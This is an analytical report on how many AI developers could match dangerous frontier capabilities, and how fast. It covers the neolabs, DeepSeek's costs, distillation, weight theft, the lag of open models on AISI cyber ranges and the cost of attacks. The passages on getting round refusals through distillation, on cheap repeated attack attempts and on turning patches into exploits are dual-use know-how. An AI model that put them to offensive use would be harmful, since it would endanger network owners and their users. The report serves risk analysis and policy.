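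Microsoft paid for OpenAI's computers partly because it feared Google's lead in AI. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about that lead, in an email that became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, even though Google had published the design. Microsoft's money helped OpenAI challenge Google, much as Compaq's had helped Conner challenge Seagate.

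Google then recovered most of the lost ground. It merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023, and two years later its Gemini 2.5 Pro was close behind OpenAI's best model, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025). Its search business also survived, and its parent company's quarterly revenue passed $100 billion for the first time in 2025. But Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as again struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had lost its lead but could still build frontier models, so OpenAI's rise added a group at the frontier without displacing any.

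### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They were hardly outsiders to the technology, since Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan had led the study of how large to make a model. They raised $124 million in their first funding round. Christensen's theory explains little about how Anthropic began, since OpenAI was already funding large language models and the founders went on to build the same kind of product. They left mainly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and the company's direction.

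Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but kept it private. Amodei has said that the company feared starting a race. Anthropic was a startup with no search business and hardly any customers, yet it made the same choice as Google. This complicates the usual explanation that Google was cautious because it was protecting its existing business, since a company may hold back a new technology for other reasons.

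Anthropic soon became a large lab itself. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that it spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) ranked a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic joint first in September 2026. By November Anthropic was a listed company worth more than a trillion dollars. If a government had reserved frontier AI for the labs that were large in 2021, it would have excluded Anthropic.

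Musk's company xAI reached the frontier even faster. He founded it in 2023, and by early 2025 Artificial Analysis ranked its Grok 3 close behind OpenAI's best model. In between, xAI built a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in about four months. The company started without a large AI business, but its founder was the richest person in the world.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best case for the view that a small outsider can catch up. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Artificial Analysis found that R1 approached the performance of the leading private models.

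Much of the excitement about R1 concerned its cost. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, which many commentators compared with the entire budget of an American lab.

DeepSeek warned in its technical report that the $6 million figure left out earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. High-Flyer had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 newer chips and that their servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed these estimates, and outsiders have little to check them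 against. But $6 million was clearly not enough for DeepSeek to reach the frontier, and a new group trying to copy it in 2025 would have needed much more.

DeepSeek made a familiar kind of model cheaper to train and run, which every large lab was also trying to do. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. The shortage of chips gave his staff a strong reason to look for savings, and they may have looked harder than their American competitors. Once DeepSeek published its methods, larger labs could use them too.

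OpenAI responded to the open models by releasing one of its own in August 2025. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) noted that the company kept its most valuable technology private. Giving away a cheaper product to protect a more expensive one shows that OpenAI at least recognized the challenge. DeepSeek has since become a larger company itself, and the forecasting company FutureSearch mentions a recent funding round of about $16 billion.

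### Six neolabs

The newest challengers, often called neolabs, are recently founded AI research companies. They usually have few staff and little or no revenue, but some have raised billions of dollars. The funding figures below for Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs, and the total for Reflection AI, come from FutureSearch.

| Neolab | Founders' previous employer | Money raised | Approach | Models released by late 2026 |
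|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Mostly OpenAI | $7 billion, before Nvidia bought a stake | Secret | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mostly OpenAI | $2 billion in its first round | Open models that customers can adapt | Inkling, Inkling 2 |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | About $4.6 billion | Open models and large-scale reinforcement learning | Beam |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | Reinforcement learning | None |
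| AMI Labs | Meta | $1.03 billion | Models that learn how the physical world behaves | None |
| Discovery Loop | Google | From Google and venture capital firms | Automating experiments in machine learning | None |

Few of the founders are outsiders in any ordinary sense. Ilya Sutskever of SSI was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati of Thinking Machines was its chief technology officer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver, who founded Ineffable, played a critical role in many of DeepMind's successes. After 27 years at Google, Dean started Discovery Loop with three other senior people from the company. Large labs trained these people and in some cases still pay for their computers.

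SSI is the smallest of them by number of employees on LinkedIn, with only 33 in July 2026, according to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. It had raised roughly $200 million for each of them. Nvidia then bought a substantial stake, which SSI expected would let it use ten times as much compute within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia agreed to the deal after looking closely at SSI's secret research, which is some evidence that the work is promising, though Nvidia also earns money whenever a lab buys more chips. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a model might be close, but none had appeared by October.

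AMI Labs may fit Christensen's pattern best. Its founder, Yann LeCun, was Meta's chief AI scientist and considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He left in late 2025, after Meta had put most of its effort into a new group that builds language models. If AMI succeeds, Meta will have missed a new technology because its resources were going to an established one. But many of the projects that large companies turn down fail, and AMI has released no model to judge it by.

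GeekWire reports that Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply the new company's computing power for at least the first year. This arrangement resembles the separate unit that Christensen recommended, although Discovery Loop is independent and has other investors.

### How far behind the neolabs are

Only two of the six have released models that outsiders can test. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, combines nine evaluations of coding, science and office work into its Intelligence Index. It replaces the tests as models improve, so an unchanged model's score can fall. Inkling scored 41 when Thinking Machines released it in July 2026, 25 in October and 12 in November. Scores are comparable only within one version of the index, and all the scores below come from version 5.

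| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46.5 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 31 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 17.7 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 12 |

OpenAI's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI has already replaced that model with a better one. The two Inkling scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*, and the other two scores come from FutureSearch. FutureSearch is probably reading the index correctly, because its score of 30.6 for Inkling 2 Small matches Artificial Analysis' score.

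Thinking Machines said in its announcement, quoted by Willison, that "Inkling is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed." According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company was aiming at customers who want to adapt a model to their own work. In the last phase of training, it used data generated by other open models, including one from Moonshot in China. Inkling was still the best open-weight model from an American lab when it came out, and Inkling 2 Small scored far higher within months. First models may therefore be a poor guide to what the neolabs will eventually build.

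Reflection published enough about Beam for a rough comparison with older models. A language model needs about six arithmetic operations in pretraining for each active parameter and each token, where a token is a short piece of text and an active parameter is one the model uses for that token. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*. Its pretraining compute was therefore about

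6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, also gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. Reflection used about as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek had almost two years earlier, and about a sixth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. It then used more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, running 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks, compared with 6,144 for under four weeks.

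Reflection reported that its Beam model matched the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning while needing only a third or a quarter as much compute to run, but called this comparison approximate. On a test of coding and other computer tasks, Beam scored 80.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3, according to Reflection. Reflection finished pretraining in less than a month, so it probably could have trained a larger model if it had been willing to wait.

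Reflection will have far more hardware for its next models. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that the company had agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 for chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre. Reflection has a small staff, about 230 people by FutureSearch's estimate, but the deal comes to around $650,000 a month per employee.

Reflection may also be less independent than it looks. SpaceX builds frontier models of its own, and either side can end their agreement with 90 days' notice. Reflection therefore barely counts as an independent group while it is training a model. But once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model regardless of what SpaceX decides. In October, Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection, hire its staff or invest more, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m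 stake* (Constantin, 2026).

Groups with much less money also develop AI models, but they mostly avoid the expense of training a very large model from scratch. Thomson Reuters developed its Thomson models with at most three dozen engineers and scientists and 368 chips. It calls them frontier models, but it did not train them from scratch. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI built OLMo 3.1 Think, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. It achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, though that is easier than matching Grok 4 on everything. Stanford HAI attributes these results to careful selection of training data.

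### Startups that fell behind

The success of OpenAI and Anthropic makes a startup's odds look better than they are. By mid-2023, at least seven young Western companies had each raised over $100 million to build general language models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Mistral. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were at the frontier in late 2026. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon hired Adept's leaders, and Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, in a deal with the company reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Shazeer had left Google because it would not release his chatbot, and he returned to help lead Gemini. Cohere and Mistral have stayed in business but have not had a leading model.

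Two in seven is somewhat better than the survival rate of entrants to the disk drive industry, which was one in six. But these seven had already raised large sums from investors, and companies that never did so leave few records. Deals that transfer a startup's employees to a larger company also hide failures, since the startup may continue in name and its investors may even profit.

The risk argument depends on how many groups succeed, so a low success rate is only partly reassuring. If six neolabs each had an independent 10% chance of reaching the frontier, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. In practice their chances are closely linked, because they compete for the same staff and chips and depend on investors' continued enthusiasm. FutureSearch is not optimistic that any of them will reach the frontier soon, and its median forecasts are October 2031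 for Reflection and 2036 for Ineffable. These companies have almost no track record, however, and Beam came about three months earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

### Disruption theory applied to AI

Followers of Christensen disagree about what his theory implies for the industry. In *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts* (2025), Efosa Ojomo of the Christensen Institute expects organisations to adopt AI first for narrow tasks that they do not consider essential. He expects the tools to move on to more important work as they improve and become cheaper, displacing older ways of doing it. He gives both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples. On this account, AI disrupts law firms or call centres whether the tools come from a startup or from one of the largest companies in the world.

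Among AI developers, the winners could be firms that already have data, customers and capital, for which AI would be a sustaining innovation. In early 2023 the business writer Ben Thompson thought Microsoft was well placed and Google's search engine was the most exposed of the big companies' products. Google's recovery and the enormous cost of compute fit the idea that AI favors established firms, but the lead held by OpenAI and Anthropic fits it less well. Part of the explanation is that Microsoft, Amazon and Google own shares in one or both of them and rent them computers, so the established companies' capital helped build the leading models even when their own laboratories did not.

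Open-weight models are better candidates for disruption in Christensen's strict sense. They started out worse than the leading closed models, cost less, and appealed to customers who wanted to run or adapt a model themselves. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had lasting protection against open models, pointing to hobbyists who were improving a small model from Meta for very little money. Open models did get much better, but the best of them were trained by companies with thousands of chips, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the leading closed models are still some months ahead.

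The leaders seem to be even further ahead in revenue. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms, several of which publish their models' weights, earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue is a bad measure of how widely people use a cheap product. If open models did the same amount of work at a tenth of the price, they would also earn about 10% as much. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.

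Whether open models displace the leaders depends on how fast customers' needs grow, as it did with small disk drives. Someone who summarises documents with AI may already have a good enough open model. A company that wants agents to do a week's programming will probably keep paying for the best model available, and its demands may grow as fast as the models improve. The leaders could then lose simple work to open models for years and keep the customers who pay most. They would still be the first to develop any new capabilities those customers wanted.

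People who fear dangerous surprises would worry that an outsider might build something the large labs could not. None of the successful newcomers has clearly done that so far. Google had a chatbot before OpenAI released one, Anthropic's founders brought their knowledge from OpenAI, and DeepSeek approached a level that American labs had already reached. Ineffable and AMI might be the first exceptions, because both are betting on methods that large labs rely on less. Silver, Ineffable's founder, led the work on AlphaZero, which Byrnes cites as a model of how quickly a machine could surpass people without imitating them. But Ineffable began with more than a billion dollars, so a government looking for the source of such a surprise could start with well-funded companies rather than hobbyists.

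## How many groups can match a dangerous capability, and how soon

A group that never leads in AI can still get a dangerous capability after someone else develops it. The capability lag is the time it needs to catch up. The lag and the number of groups that could catch up depend on which of five main routes they take.

| Route | What a group needs | Rough number of groups in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
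| Inventing the capability | Hundreds of thousands of AI chips | About five |
| Training an equivalent model later | Thousands of chips and experienced staff | A few dozen |
| Distilling a stronger model | A decent model to start from, and many of the stronger model's answers | Hundreds or thousands |
| Downloading open weights | A rented server | Tens of thousands or more |
| Stealing weights | Hackers or insiders, then a server | Very few, unless a thief posts the file |

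Only the first two numbers are based on anything like a count, and the others are order-of-magnitude guesses. The numbers differ so much because some routes let a group skip most of the work. An inventor has to run the failed experiments as well as the final training run. A later developer at least knows that the goal is possible, and often how to reach it. Someone who downloads a model skips all of this work. The estimates also depend on frontier AI continuing to need large data centres. If Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, even the first number could eventually be in the tens of thousands.

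### Who has enough computing power

AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts each developer's chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and data centres were probably running 12 to 16 million of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of that.

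| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | The electrical capacity of its data centres |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo and known chip clusters |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Its two data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | A guess from how Google divides its chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About half of Meta's 2.3 million | A guess from outside estimates |

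The remaining chips run everything from smaller language models to the software that chooses what people see on Instagram. A small fraction of them would be enough to train a model somewhat behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. At 40% of peak speed, about 1,900 H100s could do that in 90 days, which would cost $8 million at $2 per chip-hour. At least six million H100 equivalents were running outside the five leading developers, enough for some 3,000 such training runs at once.

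Far fewer than 3,000 groups could do it. The owners of those chips already use them for other work, and the final training run is only part of the cost, as DeepSeek warned about its own $6 million figure. Experience is also scarce. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes the success of the Chinese lab Z.ai partly to its years of experience. The company dates from 2019 and its first GLM model from 2021.

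The leading labs' share of computing power will probably grow. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, Epoch AI calculates that they would have about 80% within five years. But everyone else combined would have roughly 50 times as much compute as they started with. A few companies could own most of the chips even as more groups became able to train today's models. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, because companies were already approaching $1 trillion a year in spending and would soon need to spend far more.

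### Models above a compute threshold

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected how many notable models developers would train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The projection starts from each year's largest training run, which depends on investment, chip prices and how long the run lasts. It then assumes that the compute used for other models will be distributed below that run much as it was between 2010 and 2024. The middle scenario gives about 10 such models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The more extreme scenarios give 10 to 80 for 2027 and 61 to 528 for 2030.

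The number of models near the frontier grows much more slowly. In the middle scenario, only 11 models in 2030 use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest.

These are counts of models, and one developer may train several. Epoch AI leaves out secret models, counts all versions built from the same training run as one, and misses many smaller models. In 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 were notable enough to include.

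A compute threshold is also a poor guide to ability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with one seventeenth of 10²⁶ FLOP, yet it scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 with roughly 11 times as much training compute, and xAI's Grok 4 scores 147 with roughly 86 times as much. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for the two American models speculative, and all three scores have wide margins of error. Still, Moonshot roughly matched GPT-5 within six months of its release, using a small fraction of the compute.

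Groups that lack a data centre could pool chips in different places, which engineers call distributed training. The chips have to exchange updates during training, and the internet is much slower than the cables inside a data centre. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens this way. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundredth of Kimi K2.5's total. Several small owners could train a larger model together than any could alone, but they would still need enough chips between them.

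### Distillation and theft

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model to reproduce the answers. The second model learns from finished solutions, so it can skip much of the trial and error. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it improved six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta with about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own R1 model. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's model in a similar way for Inkling.

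A developer cannot distill a stronger model without access to its answers, so the model's owner can make copying harder by hiding its reasoning, banning suspicious accounts or keeping the model private. Safeguards may also help, because a copier cannot train on attack plans that the model refuses to write. But a dangerous ability may also grow out of general programming skill, which a copier can teach its own model using the same kind of answers that customers pay for.

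Stolen weights could eliminate the lag, and a thief might take a model before its developer releases it. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a portable hard drive. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered its first Llama model to selected researchers, somebody posted the weights online. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so only one more group would have it, but if a thief posted the weights online, anyone with a suitable server could run the model.

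### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the lag of open-weight models by taking the best one and finding the first closed model that scored as high. They differ mainly in what they test. Epoch AI uses its general index, described above. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from Artificial Analysis.

Others test only cyber ability, such as finding weaknesses in software and using them to break in. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Some were tasks a data analyst might manage, while others require ten years' experience. AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. Barry,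 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen public cyber benchmarks. The Decoder reported on a study by Lyptus Research, which rated 291 tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Measurement | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general | May 2026 | 4 months |
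| Raschka, general | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | Mid-2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Open models seem to be further behind in cyber ability than in general ability, but it is less clear whether they are catching up. AISI sees the cyber gap narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but its 2026 result depends on just two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from three months in 2025 to four.

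AISI has more confidence in its results from short tasks than in those from ranges, because it has fewer ranges. On one range, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept up with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. If it lost track, a better program for managing the model might help it get further.

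The lag also depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka put the model 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

A single benchmark can hide the gap. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, beating leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On the wider set of tests that Barry used, it was still more than six months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is the product of a particular era. Once two models get nearly everything right on an old test, it no longer shows which is ahead.

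### Unreleased models

All these measurements start when a closed model becomes available, but its developer had it earlier. If a lab first has a capability at time *c*, releases it at *r*, and an open equivalent appears at *o*, the published lag is *o* − *r*. The time from the first model to the first download is

*o* − *c* = (*o* − *r*) + (*r* − *c*).

The second part can be long. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026, and put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale in June. Ergo's lag of 177 days starts from Fable 5's release. If Mythos Preview was already at that level in April, the lag is about eight months. Similarly, OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out its highest cyber risk rating, Critical, for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

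Open-weight developers also have their models before the public does. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but was still holding back the weights to finish its safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. One lab may therefore be closer behind another than the published lag suggests, although people waiting to download the weights are further behind.

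AISI regards the lag as time for network defenders to prepare. Delaying a model's general release gives them more time to prepare only if they can use the model in the meantime, as the organisations with Mythos Preview could.

### When an open model might match GPT-6 Astra

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it.

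Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the most difficult category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the hard challenges. An equally capable open model would threaten many networks, but probably not the best-protected ones.

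GPT-6 Astra was publicly available by September 2026, so the lag should be counted from then, even though AISI published its result in December. With AISI's lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. With Barry's six to seven months, it would appear in March or April. Counting from December would make these dates three months too late.

This forecast assumes that open models can repeat a sudden jump as quickly as they follow ordinary progress, and AISI warns that its lag does not predict this. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. If GPT-6 Astra made a similar jump and open models kept to their old pace, the lag would be 11 to 14 months, and an open equivalent would not arrive until between August and November 2027. Barry's October figure does not show whether open models had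 already made up the earlier jump, because six to seven months before October is around April.

Developers could also decide not to publish such a model. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, though by mid-October Barry was ranking it as the best open-weight model. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Amazon and others also publish weights, so when such a capability becomes openly available depends on the least cautious developer with a good enough model.

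Distillation could also bring the date forward, as could further training of an existing base model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from training after pretraining, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Z.ai took only about two months to get from one to the other, so an open developer might match a new ability without another large pretraining run.

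Attackers might also compensate for a weaker model by letting it work longer. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, measured by how long they take a person. The best models' task length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so this gain of about 1.8 doublings equals roughly ten months of progress. Closed models gain from longer runs too, but an attacker may only need to reach a fixed level of ability. A patient attacker with an older open model could perhaps reach it before any open model matches Astra under equal conditions.

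### The cost of running a model

Running a very large downloaded model takes a lot of hardware. Storing Ergo's parameters at one byte each would take the memory of 14 H100s, which would rent for about $28 an hour at the price used above. A small criminal group could afford that, and people who don't want to rent a server can pay hosting companies by the token to use open models.

AISI compared what its tests would cost at the developers' own prices. These are its figures for short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

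| Closed model | Cost per task | Later open model of similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

In the second pair, the price of the same result fell by a factor of 45 in about five months. Some of the difference may come from Anthropic's profit margin rather than the cost of computing, but an attacker cares only about the price.

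Lower prices also allow more attempts. A long run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus attempt costs as much as 71 V4-Pro attempts. If each V4-Pro attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed 88% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing at the same step. V4-Pro did worse on the range than an Anthropic model from seven months earlier.

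Smaller models spread access even further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. The finding concerns general benchmarks, and small models may do worse at long attacks. But someone running a model on a gaming computer doesn't need a hosting company or cloud provider that might notice what the model is doing.

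Falling training costs mostly add developers, perhaps dozens, while falling running costs let more people use each published model and let each person do more with it. Ordinary criminals can now afford even expensive attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a popular program into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Publishing a fix before distributing it can therefore also help attackers.

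### Attackers in late 2026

British officials became more alarmed over the autumn. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Software companies were already finding and fixing many more flaws, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them.

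Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. It explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models. The NCSC did not say how many attacks involved each. It added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the AI agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker lacked. The agents made attacks faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper.

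NCSC's tone changed again after AISI's Zero Energy result. The agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for all organisations. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agency wanted organisations to reassess their resilience.

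Axios reported in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but this does not show that they used an open model, because open-source agent software can also direct a closed one. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with mostly closed AI. Groups that rely on closed models are not independent, because a developer that identifies them can cut them off, though resellers make them harder to identify.

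If the NCSC is right that attackers are still using old weaknesses, they can already do a lot of damage with the models they have. A longer lag before the next open model would then mainly help organisations that have dealt with those weaknesses.

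## Whether fewer AI developers would mean less risk

If dozens of developers could match a dangerous capability and thousands of people could then download it, having fewer developers seems obviously better. The chance that at least one of *n* independent groups causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is each group's chance of causing one, and this total rises with *n*. If *p* is 2%, the total is 9.6% for five groups and 64% for fifty. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how the total changes with *n*. While the total is small, it is close to *np*, and halving the number of groups nearly halves it. But with *p* still at 2%, going from 300 groups to 150 lowers the total only from 99.8% to 95%. Byrnes imagines tens of thousands of groups. With just ten thousand, keeping the total under 10% would require *p* to be below about one in 95,000.

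### Groups that are not alike

Failures may have a common cause. Most developers train similar models with similar methods, so a flaw in one developer's model may be in every developer's. If half of each developer's 2% risk comes from such a shared flaw, the chance of at least one failure among n developers becomes 1 − 0.99 × 0.99ⁿ.

| Source of each group's 2% risk | 5 groups | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
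| The group's own mistakes | 9.6% | 64% |
| Half its own mistakes, half a shared flaw | 5.9% | 40% |
| A flaw that all groups share | 2% | 2% |

Removing groups does nothing about a shared flaw.

Groups also differ in how careful they are. Five careful groups with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of 4.9%. Adding one careless group with a 20% risk raises that to 24%, about as much as adding another 22 careful groups would. Which groups a policy excludes can therefore matter more than how many, and a rule based on size will exclude the careless groups only if they are the small ones.

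Groups may also make one another safer through their research. Suppose that each newcomer's safety research lowers every group's risk by a fraction *h*. While the total risk is small, adding a newcomer to *n* existing groups reduces it only if *h* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1). A second group would have to cut everyone's risk by more than half, a sixth by more than about 17%, and a fifty-first by more than about 2%. The required reduction gets smaller as the field grows, but the chance that one more group finds something the others have missed probably gets smaller too.

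### A model of racing

In these examples, competition doesn't affect how careful a group is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what happens when it does. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, which they assume will transform the world. Three other quantities matter:

- **Capability, *c*.** Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill mostly decides the race, and a low *μ* means that cutting corners can win it.
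- **Safety, *s*.** Each team chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Enmity, *e*.** This measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster.

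Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and a win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the team also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

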